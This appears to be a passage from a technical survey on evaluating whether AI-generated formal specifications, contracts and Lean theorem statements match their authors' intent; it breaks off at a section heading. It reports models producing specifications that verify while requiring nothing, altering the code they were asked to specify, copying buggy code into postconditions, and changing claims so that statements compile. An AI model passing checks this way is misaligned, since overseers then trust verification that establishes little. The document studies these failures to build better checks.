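# Measuring whether a generated specification matches intent

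## What it means for a specification to match intent

A formal specification states what a program should do, or what a theorem claims, in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Engineers and mathematicians used to write specifications by hand, but language models now write them from requirements in plain English, often along with the program and the proof. A successful proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification matches what the author of the requirement meant. Researchers call a specification *faithful* when it matches that intent.

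Specialists use the word "specification" loosely. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, describes a September 2025 seminar at which some participants meant a description of a program's expected behaviour, while others would have counted nearly any software artefact, including code. For measurement, the workable definition is a narrow one, a statement that a machine can check against a program or a proof. Tests, contracts and theorem statements all qualify.

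### Tests, contracts and theorem statements

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, includes a function that deletes the element at position $k$ of an array, counting from zero. A **test** for it is one input with its expected output, such as `[1,2,3,4,5]` and $k=2$ with the output `[1,2,4,5]`. A **contract** covers all inputs and has two parts. The precondition is what the program may assume about its input, here that $k$ is smaller than the length of the array. The postcondition is what must be true of the output: it is one element shorter than the input, with everything before position $k$ unchanged and everything after it moved one place to the left. A **theorem statement** is a closed logical sentence. It can assert that this function meets its contract for every array and every permitted $k$, or it can have nothing to do with programs, as with "the square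 root of 2 is irrational". Autoformalization is the machine translation of such statements from natural language into a formal language.

Kinds of specification differ in how much a successful check establishes. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), testing covers finitely many inputs, runtime checks catch a violation only when one happens, and proofs cover every permitted input. For contracts, a verifier supplies the proof. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver. Lean, the language used in Ye and colleagues' benchmark, is a proof assistant, in which a person or a model writes the proof and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it.

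None of these tools takes the requirement as input. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting to show why this matters. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, and a verifier will prove that it does. The paper also uses 182 Dafny examples in which the contract and the English requirement disagree, and all 182 verify. These examples show that code can verify against a contract that doesn't match the requirement, but not how often this happens in practice, because the benchmark they come from admits only examples that verify.

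### Intent as a set of behaviours

For a program that takes an input and returns an output, intent has a simple mathematical form, which Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, set out. Let $R$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ such that the author would call $y$ a right output for input $x$. It has to be a set of pairs, because one input may have several right outputs ("return any route between the two cities"). Let $S$ be the set of pairs that the specification accepts. The specification is faithful when

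$$S = R.$$

A specification $S$ can fail to match the intent $R$ in two ways. If some input-output pair is in $S$ but not in $R$, the specification accepts a wrong output and is *too weak*. If some pair is in $R$ but not in $S$, it rejects a correct output and is *too strong*. A specification can have both faults, on different pairs.

A verifier establishes that $(x, p(x))$ is in $S$ for every input $x$ that the precondition permits, where $p$ is the program. If the specification is too weak, the verifier may certify a wrong program, and if it is too strong, a correct program may fail to verify. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, found a specification that was too weak while building a benchmark. The task was to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. An early postcondition did not require each returned position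 to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer `[-9,-8]`.

The pairs in this formulation don't include running time, changes to files, or messages to other programs. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for an asynchronous event handler. Most published measurements concern self-contained functions, where the formulation fits well.

### Why preconditions run the other way

The definitions of too weak and too strong take for granted that $x$ is an input the author wants the program to handle. But a pair can also get into $S$ because the precondition admits an input that the author meant to exclude, and this error has the opposite effect on programs. A program $p$ meets a contract with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$ when

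$$\forall x.\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, p(x)).$$

$P$ stands to the left of the arrow. The more inputs it admits, the more cases the program has to get right.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a function that deletes the element at index $k$ from an array of length $n$. The correct precondition is $k < n$. If a model writes $k < n-1$, the contract is too weak. For `[1,2,3,4,5]`, it excludes $k=4$, a valid request to delete the last element, so a program that returns the wrong result for that input still verifies. If the model writes $k < n+1$, the contract is too strong. It admits $k=5$, one place past the end, where the postcondition requires a four-element result in which all five original elements keep their places. No output can satisfy that, so even a correct implementation fails to verify.

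A contract is weaker if its precondition admits too few inputs and stronger if it admits too many. Agarwal et al. and Ye et al. therefore score the precondition and postcondition separately, and score the postcondition only on inputs that are valid under the standard of comparison.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) reach the same asymmetry by considering how a formula is used. A formula that a system enforces as a guarantee must be at least as strong as the intent, while one that it relies on as an assumption must be no stronger than the intent. Neither has to match the intent exactly. Someone mainly worried about certifying a wrong program can accept a postcondition that is stronger than intended, although some correct programs will then fail to verify.

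### Theorem statements and the same claim

A mathematical statement can also be too weak or too strong. Hypotheses act like preconditions, so adding one weakens the claim. For example, the conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes becomes easy to check if we add the hypothesis "less than 100". If we drop "greater than 2", it becomes false, since 2 is not such a sum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) explains why to check in both directions. A statement strictly stronger than the intended one implies everything the intended one implies, so a check that looks only at consequences will miss the change.

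The set formulation does not carry over to theorem statements, though. A contract either accepts or rejects each input-output pair, and two contracts that agree on every pair are interchangeable for a verifier. A closed theorem statement has no free inputs, so it has a single truth value, and agreement on that value is almost no evidence that two statements mean the same thing. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard absurd example, in which "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because Lean's mathematical library proves both. To show that one implies the other, a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. A stronger prover makes the problem worse, since it can prove more unrelated truths equivalent.

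A faithful theorem statement has to make the same claim as the original, but researchers have not agreed on what that means. Lean has a built-in notion of equality by definition, under which two statements are the same if computing and unfolding definitions turns one into the other. Li and colleagues find this too narrow. It treats $1+1=2$ and $2=2$ as the same statement, because Lean can compute $1+1$, but it treats $x+y=z$ and $y+x=z$ as different. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) proposes a criterion under which $a<b$ and $a+1<b+1$ are different statements because they compare different quantities. Many mathematicians would consider that difference unimportant. Anyone who scores theorem statements has to decide which rewordings are harmless.

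### One request, two intentions

For programs, the sets presuppose that $R$ is known, but even a request to remove duplicates from a list can leave $R$ unclear. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a popular set of Python programming tasks. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, the description allows the program either to keep one copy of the 2 or to drop it altogether. The programmer wanted both copies removed, so the right output is `[1,3,4]`.

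GPT-4 produced two postconditions. The *size assertion* says that the input and the output contain equally many distinct values:

`len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))`

The input has four distinct values and `[1,3,4]` has three, so this assertion rejects the right answer. The *count assertion* says that every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input:

`all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)`

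This specification accepts `[1,3,4]`, and Endres and colleagues treat it as the one that matches the programmer's intent. It also accepts the empty list, because a condition on every element of an empty list holds automatically. Lahiri's later version fixes this by adding a second line, which requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the output. The table applies all three versions to the input `[1,2,3,2,4]`.

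| Output | Right? | Size assertion | Count assertion | Count assertion plus Lahiri's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,3,4]` | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `[1,2,3,4]` | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `[]` | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| `[7,8,9,10]` | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `[1,1,3,4]` | no | rejects | accepts | accepts |

The size assertion is both too strong and too weak. It would be too weak even for a programmer who wanted to keep one copy of each number, since it accepts four numbers unrelated to the input. The repaired version is still too weak, because it allows the program to repeat the 1. It also accepts `[4,3,1]`, which is an error only if the author cares about order, and "remove duplicates" does not specify whether order matters.

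This kind of ambiguity also occurs outside toy problems. Acar and Goldweber discuss the security rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One formalization requires any valid credential. Another requires both sides to present certificates, and a stricter one adds a signed token that authorizes payments. Each is a reasonable reading of "authenticated", and only background facts, such as an industry standard the service must follow, can narrow the choice. In terms of sets, the sentence fits several different $R$s, and a specification can be faithful to one but not another.

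### Substitutes for the author

Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification. Unlike a program, which can be checked against its specification, a specification can be checked only against what somebody had in mind. *SWE-Proof* (2026), in which models must resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs, describes an episode where the desired behaviour included returning exactly the string `0-0-0` after a certain overflow error. The verifier accepted the model's specification, but all three judges on the audit panel rejected it for omitting that requirement. Inspecting the specification's internal logic could not have revealed the gap. Over a run of 500 episodes, the panel faulted specifications for faithfulness in 48.6% of cases, and for each of four other properties in between 3.0% and 11.2%. These rates reflect the panel's opinion, which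 may differ from the user's.

Every automatic measure therefore uses a substitute for the author's own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues use test cases from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Endres and colleagues state that they take a reference implementation and its tests as the ground truth for the user's intent, and they score postconditions partly by the buggy programs each one rejects. Ye and colleagues compare the generated specification with one that people wrote and reviewed. Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification back into English and another compare the result with the requirement.

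A substitute for intent includes decisions that the description may leave open. For example, the reference program for the duplicates task drops both copies of the 2. If a model reads the description the other way and writes a flawless specification for that reading, the specification will fail against this reference. The failure shows that the specification doesn't match what this programmer wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's skill at formalization, because the description allows both readings.

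### "Sound" and "complete"

The words "sound" and "complete" do not have fixed meanings in the literature on specifications. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, whereas Agarwal and colleagues and *VerusEval* (2026) call it sound if it does not accept incorrect behaviour. Preconditions complicate the terms further.

| Work | A "sound" postcondition | A "sound" precondition |
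|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | accepts right outputs | no separate definition |
| Xie and colleagues | accepts right outputs | rejects invalid inputs |
| Agarwal and colleagues | rejects wrong outputs | rejects invalid inputs |
| Ye and colleagues | rejects wrong outputs | accepts valid inputs |

In each row of the table, "complete" names the converse property. Xie and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both define the terms by which *programs* meet the specification, so what "sound" requires of a precondition is the reverse of what it requires of a postcondition. They differ in that one group calls a specification sound if every right program meets it, and the other if only right programs do. Agarwal and colleagues define the terms by which inputs and pairs the specification accepts, so "sound" works the same way for preconditions and postconditions. A reader can interpret a reported rate for "sound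 and complete" together without knowing which definition the paper uses, but needs the definition to interpret a rate for either word alone.

A specification's *acceptance score* is the share of correct behaviours it accepts, and its *rejection score* is the share of wrong behaviours it rejects. On the five outputs in the table for `[1,2,3,2,4]`, the count assertion has an acceptance score of 1 out of 1 and a rejection score of 2 out of 4. Both scores are needed because the postcondition `true` accepts everything, which gives it a perfect acceptance score but a rejection score of 0.

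A *measure* *passes* or *fails* a specification, and it can be wrong in two ways: a *false pass*, when it passes an unfaithful specification, and a *false alarm*, when it fails a faithful one. The repaired postcondition for the duplicates task rejects 3 of the 4 wrong outputs in the table. Without the row for `[1,1,3,4]`, it would reject all 3 that remain, so a measure built on the shorter table would pass it even though it is still too weak. False alarms arise when the standard of comparison is wrong, for instance when a test lists only one right output but the author would have been happy with several.

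To count a measure's errors, researchers usually have to compare it with another measure. For example, Agarwal and colleagues report that a model judge missed 26% of the failures their tests caught. Here the tests serve as the ground truth, so the count excludes any unfaithful specification that both the tests and the judge missed.

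## Ruling out specifications that pass a checker but say little

The two easiest measures of a generated specification don't require knowing what its author meant. The *compile rate* is the share of specifications that the formal language's own tools can read, meaning that every name refers to something and every expression has a suitable type. The *verification rate* is the share for which a verifier also proves that the accompanying program meets the specification. A theorem statement has no accompanying program, so the nearest equivalent is the share of statements that an automatic prover can prove. A specification that doesn't compile is useless, so it makes sense to start with these measures.

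### Three versions of one theorem

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. *The Faithfulness Gap* gives three Lean versions of the theorem for a set $K$ of real numbers and a function $f$.

| Version | Hypotheses | Conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $K$ is compact and non-empty, $f$ is continuous on $K$ | some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ | yes |
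| B | $K$ is compact, $f$ is continuous on $K$ | same as A | no |
| C | same as A | for every $y$ in $K$, some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y) \le f(x)$ | yes |

All three compile. Version B is false because the empty set is compact and has no element where a maximum could occur. Version C swaps "some $x$" and "every $y$", which makes it trivial to prove by choosing $x = y$. Trying to prove each statement may therefore expose B, but it won't expose C. Failing to prove B also wouldn't show that it is false, since automatic provers fail on many true statements.

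B is the most literal translation. The English sentence leaves out the condition that the set is non-empty because mathematicians take it for granted, but a faithful formalization has to include it.

*The Faithfulness Gap* also reports how often these checks catch errors that mechanical rules introduced into Lean statements. Compiling flagged 11.4% of the altered statements and attempting a proof flagged 41.2%, while each check wrongly flagged no more than 3% of the faithful ones. The abstract gives 41.2% as the figure for type-checking, but the results table lists it under provability. These rates show which check is stronger, but not how many errors either would catch in practice, because models make a different mix of errors.

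### How many compiling statements are wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how often formalizations compile and how often they are faithful, using 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks. They tested eight systems: two general-purpose models, three models specialized in formalization, two trained to write Lean proofs, and an agent that could search Lean's library and read compiler errors. A formalization counted as faithful if it compiled and two model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. This criterion matched the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases.

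Every system compiled more statements than the judges passed, with gaps from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The agent had the largest gap, compiling 87.2% of the statements while the judges passed 57.7%. Three reviewers read all 67 of the agent's statements that compiled but that the judges rejected. By majority, they found 54 wrong and 13 faithful, so real errors account for 23.8 of the 29.5 points. Two further models reviewed the other seven systems' failures, and for six of those systems they judged 78% to 100% of the failures to be real errors.

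The gap is a share of all the statements, so it can't be large for a system whose statements seldom compile. Someone deciding whether to trust a statement because it compiles needs to know the share of compiling statements that fail. GPT-5.2 without tools had a gap of only 4.0 points, but only 54 of its statements compiled, and 9 of those (1 in 6) failed, compared with 1 in 3 for the agent. For both proof-writing models, more than half of the compiling statements failed, although one had a gap of just 6.5 points.

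Compiler feedback explains much of the agent's gap between compiling and passing the judges. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages and no other tool, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203. The number that passed the judges rose from 45 to 127, so nearly half of the newly compiling statements failed. Feedback produced many more faithful statements, but error messages only help the model make a statement compile, and the model can do that by changing the claim.

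Two of the agent's statements illustrate such errors. The first is based on a textbook theorem that gives conditions for an analytic function to have a logarithm. One condition is that the function sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of this condition mentions a loop in the domain but never uses it. A loop that stays at one point satisfies the rest, so the condition always holds. The second is based on a theorem that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis of the agent's version but lacks the identity. The statement is therefore false, but one of the two judges gave it 10 out of 10.

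Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements without tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge, passed 83.3% for each, leaving gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points. But two further models reviewed the 54 failures and attributed only 4 to translation errors, and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. For these two systems, the compile rate may therefore be a better estimate of translation accuracy than the judge's score. The evidence is incomplete, since nobody reviewed the statements that the judge passed, Opus 5.5 helped to review its own output, and both tested models may have seen the public textbooks in training.

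### Verified specifications with no postcondition

Verification is a stricter test than compiling, but a program can meet a specification because the specification requires nothing. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) counts how often this happens with contracts for Java methods. It tests 11 prompt configurations from three earlier projects (SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench) and two classical tools. Each configuration ran with six language models on two benchmarks, of 120 and 662 methods, for a total of 136 runs including the classical tools. The verifier was OpenJML, which checks Java code against contracts written as annotations.

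The runs produced 14,936 verified specifications. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, 5.6% came with code that the model had changed, and 25.7% had at least one of these faults.

| Method | Verified specifications | No postcondition | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini (classical) | 556 | 16.7% | 0% |
| Daikon (classical) | 193 | 21.2% | 0% |
| SpecGen prompts | 4,552 | 33.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoSpec prompts | 4,476 | 35.7% | 0.1% |
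| FormalBench prompts | 5,159 | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| All | 14,936 | 22.7% | 5.6% |

In 1,888 cases the output contained no annotations, so the verifier had processed only the original program. One model with an AutoSpec prompt reached a verification rate of 38.5% on the larger benchmark, but all 255 of its verified outputs had no annotations.

The 22.7% figure depends heavily on the prompt, as the table shows, and it may differ for newer models, since several of the six tested, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama-34B, were old by 2026. It is also a lower bound on empty specifications in these runs, because Misu and colleagues counted only missing postconditions, which excludes specifications whose only postcondition is `ensures true`.

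Both faults are easy to detect. A check for the first confirms that the contract has a postcondition and that the postcondition mentions the result or whatever the program is supposed to change. A check for the second removes the annotations from the output and compares the remaining code with the original. Misu and colleagues allowed extra braces and helper methods without side effects, but counted a changed signature or method body as a failure, since the verifier had checked a different program. They scored these outputs as zero and kept them in the denominator, because dropping them would have rewarded a system for producing them.

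The verification rate overstates quality in other languages too. *VerusEval* covers 13,716 generated Verus files. Of those that verified, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a flag: a vacuity check, tests on input-output pairs, and a comparison with a reference contract. Some of the flags are false alarms, because the comparison flags a contract whenever the verifier fails to complete a proof.

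The verification rate can also understate quality. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add the specifications needed to verify 303 C functions. VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory directly, needs many hints about how data is laid out. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions, but only 31.4% of the functions verified. In a sample of failures that the researchers repaired by hand, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of this kind of verifier. The 92% is generous, since some of the inputs already contained formal contracts for the models to keep. Still, the verification rate counts a function as a failure even when its contract is right and only the hints around it are wrong.

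### Assumptions that no input satisfies

In the study by Misu and colleagues, Houdini had the highest verification rates, 94.2% and 66.9%, compared with 68.3% and 37.6% for the best prompt configurations. Houdini fills in templates to produce many candidate annotations, runs the verifier, and deletes each candidate that the verifier refutes. This works for postconditions, but the verifier assumes preconditions hold instead of checking them, so candidate preconditions accumulate until they contradict one another. Of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input tried.

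Such a contract verifies because, if $P(x)$ is never true, the implication $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, p(x))$ holds for any program $p$ and any postcondition $Q$. A postcondition that is always true has the same effect. *VerusEval* turns both faults into statements for the verifier to prove:

$$\forall x.\ \neg P(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x, y.\ Q(x, y).$$

A contract is vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition $P$ or if its postcondition $Q$ accepts every input-output pair. A verifier may be able to prove either fault, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the fault is absent, because the verifier may have run out of time or lacked a needed fact. One input that satisfies $P$ rules out the first fault, and one pair that $Q$ rejects rules out the second.

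The second test ignores the precondition, so it can pass a contract that requires nothing of the output. For example, if $P$ is $n > 0$ and $Q$ is $n \ge 0$, where $n$ is the input, the contract passes because $Q$ fails for $n = -1$. But $Q$ holds for every permitted input, whatever the program returns. We can catch this by first finding an input that satisfies $P$, and then using the verifier to try to prove $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)$ for all $x$ and $y$.

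These faults also get into training and test data. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a dataset of Verus programs had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify. It filtered the dataset by asking a model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each task was trivial and taking the majority answer, which left 67 tasks. A proof that a postcondition is always true is stronger evidence than a vote, though a model may also detect specifications that are nearly trivial.

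A specification can also be vacuous in part. For example, a system in which no request ever occurs satisfies the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant. Researchers in model checking, which tests whether a system satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time, worked on this problem in the 1990s. Beer and colleagues, and later Kupferman and Vardi in a more general form, called a result vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything without changing the result. If the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In the example, that means replacing "eventually followed by a grant" with "false". If the system still satisfies the formula, it never makes a request.

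The same idea exposes version C of the extreme value theorem. C is still provable without the hypotheses that $K$ is compact and $f$ is continuous, whereas version A becomes false if either is removed. Textbook theorems sometimes include unnecessary hypotheses, so finding an unnecessary one is a reason to look at a statement, not proof that it is unfaithful. A more decisive test for contradictory hypotheses is to replace the conclusion with "false" and try to prove the result. If that succeeds, no object satisfies the hypotheses.

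### Trying a trivial program

Some specifications are far from vacuous but still accept a program that does no work. The incomplete sorting specification, for example, accepts a program that always returns the empty list. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) searches for such programs automatically. It uses a language model to translate verified Dafny programs into Verus, and each round's successful translations become examples for the next, so accepting a trivial specification would lead the model to write more of them.

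In this check, a model receives the generated specification and tries to write a very simple program that meets it, such as one that returns an empty array, along with any proof the verifier needs. If the program verifies, the system discards the specification. Aggarwal and colleagues note that this catches subtle omissions, such as a missing condition on the array's length in a specification for an array function. They also search the text for constructs that switch the verifier off, such as `assume(false)`, which lets the verifier prove anything that follows.

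A verified trivial program is strong evidence against a specification, because anyone can inspect the program and see what the specification allows. It isn't quite conclusive, because the trivial program is sometimes the right one. A function that resets a counter, for example, should return zero whatever its input. A search that finds no trivial program is much weaker evidence in the specification's favor, since the model may have missed one or failed to prove that it meets the specification.

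For the duplicates task from HumanEval, the check would flag the count assertion, which accepts the empty list. It would pass Lahiri's repaired version, although a program can still satisfy that version by computing the right answer and then repeating the first element.

To find that program, a model has to know what the task is. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) includes a prompt for Verus that gives the model the task description, the contract and some examples of wrong programs. The model must supply a Rust expression that verifies but violates the described behaviour. The model also learns from the prompt that the contract was deliberately weakened. In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows whether the contract has such a gap, and someone must still decide whether the program violates the requirement.

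### Specifications copied from the code

None of these checks will catch a specification that describes a buggy program accurately. Suppose a model reads a program $p$ and writes the postcondition $y = p(x)$. The verifier then has to prove

$$\forall x.\ P(x) \Rightarrow p(x) = p(x),$$

which is true of every program. The specification isn't vacuous, since it rejects every output but one for each input, and a trivial program won't meet it unless $p$ is trivial itself. But wherever $p$ has a bug, the specification accepts the wrong output and rejects the right one. Real specifications seldom repeat the code word for word, but the closer they come, the easier they are to verify and the less the verification establishes.

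Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The programs covered 500 problems. Three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) wrote contracts, and the verifier Frama-C checked them.

On the correct programs, the models did best when they saw only the code:

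| What the model saw | Specifications that verified |
|---|---|
| Code only | 341 of 1,500 (22.7%) |
| Requirement and code | 277 of 1,500 (18.5%) |
| Requirement and function signature | 139 of 1,500 (9.3%) |

In one problem, a diamond of cells grows step by step, and the task is to count the cells in the $n$-th diamond. The program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition that followed the text, and the verifier couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the formula. The second specification independently checks the program, but it counts as a failure in the verification rate.

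The incorrect programs are the sharper test, since a faithful specification should fail to verify against them. The models were given the requirement and the code, with no hint that the code was wrong. Across the three models, 185 of 2,709 attempts (6.8%) verified anyway. The rate for correct programs was 18.5%, about 2.7 times as high, so a successful verification in this set-up is only modest evidence that the program is right. For GPT-5.5 alone, the rates were 3.7% for incorrect programs and 25.2% for correct ones, a ratio of nearly 7.

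Wang and colleagues divided the 185 cases into 111 "misled" specifications, which had followed the buggy code, and 74 "weak" ones, which were too loose to expose the bug. Their automatic method for separating the two is questionable. It runs the buggy program on contest tests and checks for violations of the specification. But if the verifier has proved a postcondition for that program, the postcondition should hold on every permitted input, whether it is empty or copies the bug, so any violations should come mainly from inputs that the precondition excludes. Human labels for a sample of 150 specifications are better evidence, and they also show more misled specifications (48) than weak ones (27).

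Failure to verify against a buggy program is also poor evidence that a specification is faithful, because Frama-C may have run out of time or the specification may be wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 wrote 694 well-formed specifications that failed to verify against the incorrect programs. The automatic method classified 235 of them as matching the requirement and 156 as wrong, and couldn't classify the other 303.

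## Testing a specification on right and wrong input-output pairs

An evaluator needs evidence from outside the program to catch a specification that copies the program's bugs. The simplest way is to collect input-output pairs that somebody has already labelled right or wrong and check which ones the specification accepts. An evaluator can score a specification this way before any code exists.

The evaluator needs four kinds of test case. Valid and invalid inputs test the precondition, which should accept the valid ones and reject the invalid ones. Right and wrong outputs for valid inputs test the postcondition in the same way.

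### One search problem, four faulty specifications

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the design with a search problem. The input is a sorted array and a number $k$, and the output is the leftmost position of $k$, counting from zero, or −1 if $k$ is absent. In the table, $A$ is the array `[10,20,20,20,30]`. Each row gives a case and a specification that gets it wrong.

| Kind of case | Case | Faulty specification | Result |
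|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | $A$, $k=20$ | precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | rejects a valid input |
| Invalid input | `[3,2,3]`, $k=2$ | precondition checks only the array's length | accepts an unsorted array |
| Right output | $A$, $k=24$, output −1 | postcondition doesn't allow −1 | rejects a right output |
| Wrong output | $A$, $k=20$, output 3 | postcondition allows any position that holds $k$ | accepts a wrong output |

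Without wrong outputs, an evaluator would miss the fault in the last row.

To turn the cases into scores, let $V$ and $I$ be the sets of valid and invalid inputs, and let $G$ and $W$ be the sets of right and wrong input-output pairs. The precondition $P$ has an acceptance score $A_P$ and a rejection score $R_P$:

$$A_P = \frac{|\{x \in V : P \text{ accepts } x\}|}{|V|}, \qquad R_P = \frac{|\{x \in I : P \text{ rejects } x\}|}{|I|}.$$

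The postcondition $Q$ has the corresponding scores on pairs:

$$A_Q = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in G : Q \text{ accepts } (x,y)\}|}{|G|}, \qquad R_Q = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in W : Q \text{ rejects } (x,y)\}|}{|W|}.$$

In Spec-Harness, Misu and colleagues compute all four scores and call them PreCorr, PreComp, PostCorr and PostComp. Agarwal and colleagues pass a specification only if all four equal 1.

Separate scores show which part of a contract to change, and in which direction. Misu and colleagues describe a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's contract for this method verified, but its precondition excludes valid characters such as `+`, which lowers $A_P$. Its postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter produce some uppercase letter, so it accepts `Q` as the output for `a`, which lowers $R_Q$. A single overall score wouldn't show that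 the precondition should be looser and the postcondition tighter. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) locates faults more finely by splitting the requirement into small parts and generating tests for each, so that a failed test points to a particular clause.

A high score in one direction can also be misleading. On the two Java benchmarks, Houdini's contradictory preconditions had a rejection score of at least 0.75 on 49% and 43% of the tasks that had invalid inputs, but an acceptance score that high on only 8% and 5% of all tasks.

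### How to evaluate a formula on one case

A Python assertion can run directly on each input-output pair. But a formula written for a verifier may contain "for every integer" or a recursive definition, which ordinary code can't always evaluate. Lahiri proposed in 2024 to evaluate such formulas symbolically, using the verifier to check them on concrete test values.

Misu and colleagues do this with a *stub*, a copy of the method that fixes the inputs and returns a chosen output instead of running the original code. For the wrong output in the search example, the stub fixes the array $A$ and $k=20$ and returns 3. The verifier then attempts two proofs:

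$$\text{accept: } P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } P(x) \land \neg Q(x,y).$$

If the postcondition requires the leftmost position, the verifier can prove that it rejects the pair, because position 1 also holds 20. If the postcondition allows any position that holds $k$, the verifier can prove that it accepts the pair, which exposes the fault.

Because the formulas include $P(x)$, a precondition that wrongly excludes a valid input makes the contract accept every output for that input. This lowers the postcondition's rejection score even if the postcondition is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this effect by evaluating the postcondition alone.

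Sometimes the verifier completes neither proof, and the check is *undecided*. Misu and colleagues allow 300 seconds for each proof and leave undecided checks out of the denominators. Suppose the verifier checks 20 wrong outputs, proves that the specification rejects 4 and accepts 4, and leaves 12 undecided. The rejection score is then 4 out of 8, or 50%. Counting every failure to prove acceptance as a rejection would raise it to 16 out of 20, or 80%. A complicated formula could then get a high rejection score just because the verifier couldn't analyse it.

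Leaving out undecided checks can bias the score, because the decided cases may be the easier ones. Lahiri notes that verifiers have particular trouble with recursive definitions on complex inputs. The true score in this example could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so an evaluator should report the number of undecided checks beside it.

Lahiri's symbolic testing method found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human experts had missed. For example, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny postcondition for a method that returns the elements common to two arrays. The postcondition required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbade repeats. Reviewers labelled it "strong", but it accepts an empty result even when the arrays share elements.

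When the verifier can't decide a case, Agarwal and colleagues compile the specification to ordinary Rust code and run it. A condition on every position from 0 to $n$ becomes a loop over those positions. This works only for supported data types and when each quantifier ranges over a bounded set of values. Agarwal and colleagues extended an existing Verus feature to handle sets, maps and conditions on several variables at once. They also dropped the feature's proof that the compiled code agrees with the specification, because that proof can fail even when the code works on the test being run.

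A compiled check can still run out of time or memory. A specification must give the expected answer on every case to pass, so even a correct one fails if any case is left undecided. But for at least 86% of the problems, some model wrote a specification that passed every case. The format restrictions, undecided checks and bad labels therefore made at most 14% of the problems unsolvable.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, use a third technique, based on how Dafny treats method calls. When one method calls another, the verifier uses only the contract of the called method and ignores its code. Suppose a test searches `[3,2,1,3]` for the number 2 and asserts that the answer is 1. To prove the assertion, the verifier has to show that the contract permits the call and leaves no other answer possible:

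$$P(x) \land \forall y.\ (Q(x,y) \Rightarrow y = 1).$$

This rules out every wrong output for that input, not just a few chosen ones. A contradictory postcondition would satisfy the formula too, so Faria and colleagues also verify the method's code against the contract. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was right about −1 and non-negative answers but allowed any number below −1. The method's code verified, but none of the test assertions did.

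However, an assertion may fail only because the verifier could not decide whether it holds. More than half of the 110 programs in the study needed extra hints for the verifier, often in the test code itself. A missing hint can make a faithful contract look too weak.

### Wrong outputs from real programs

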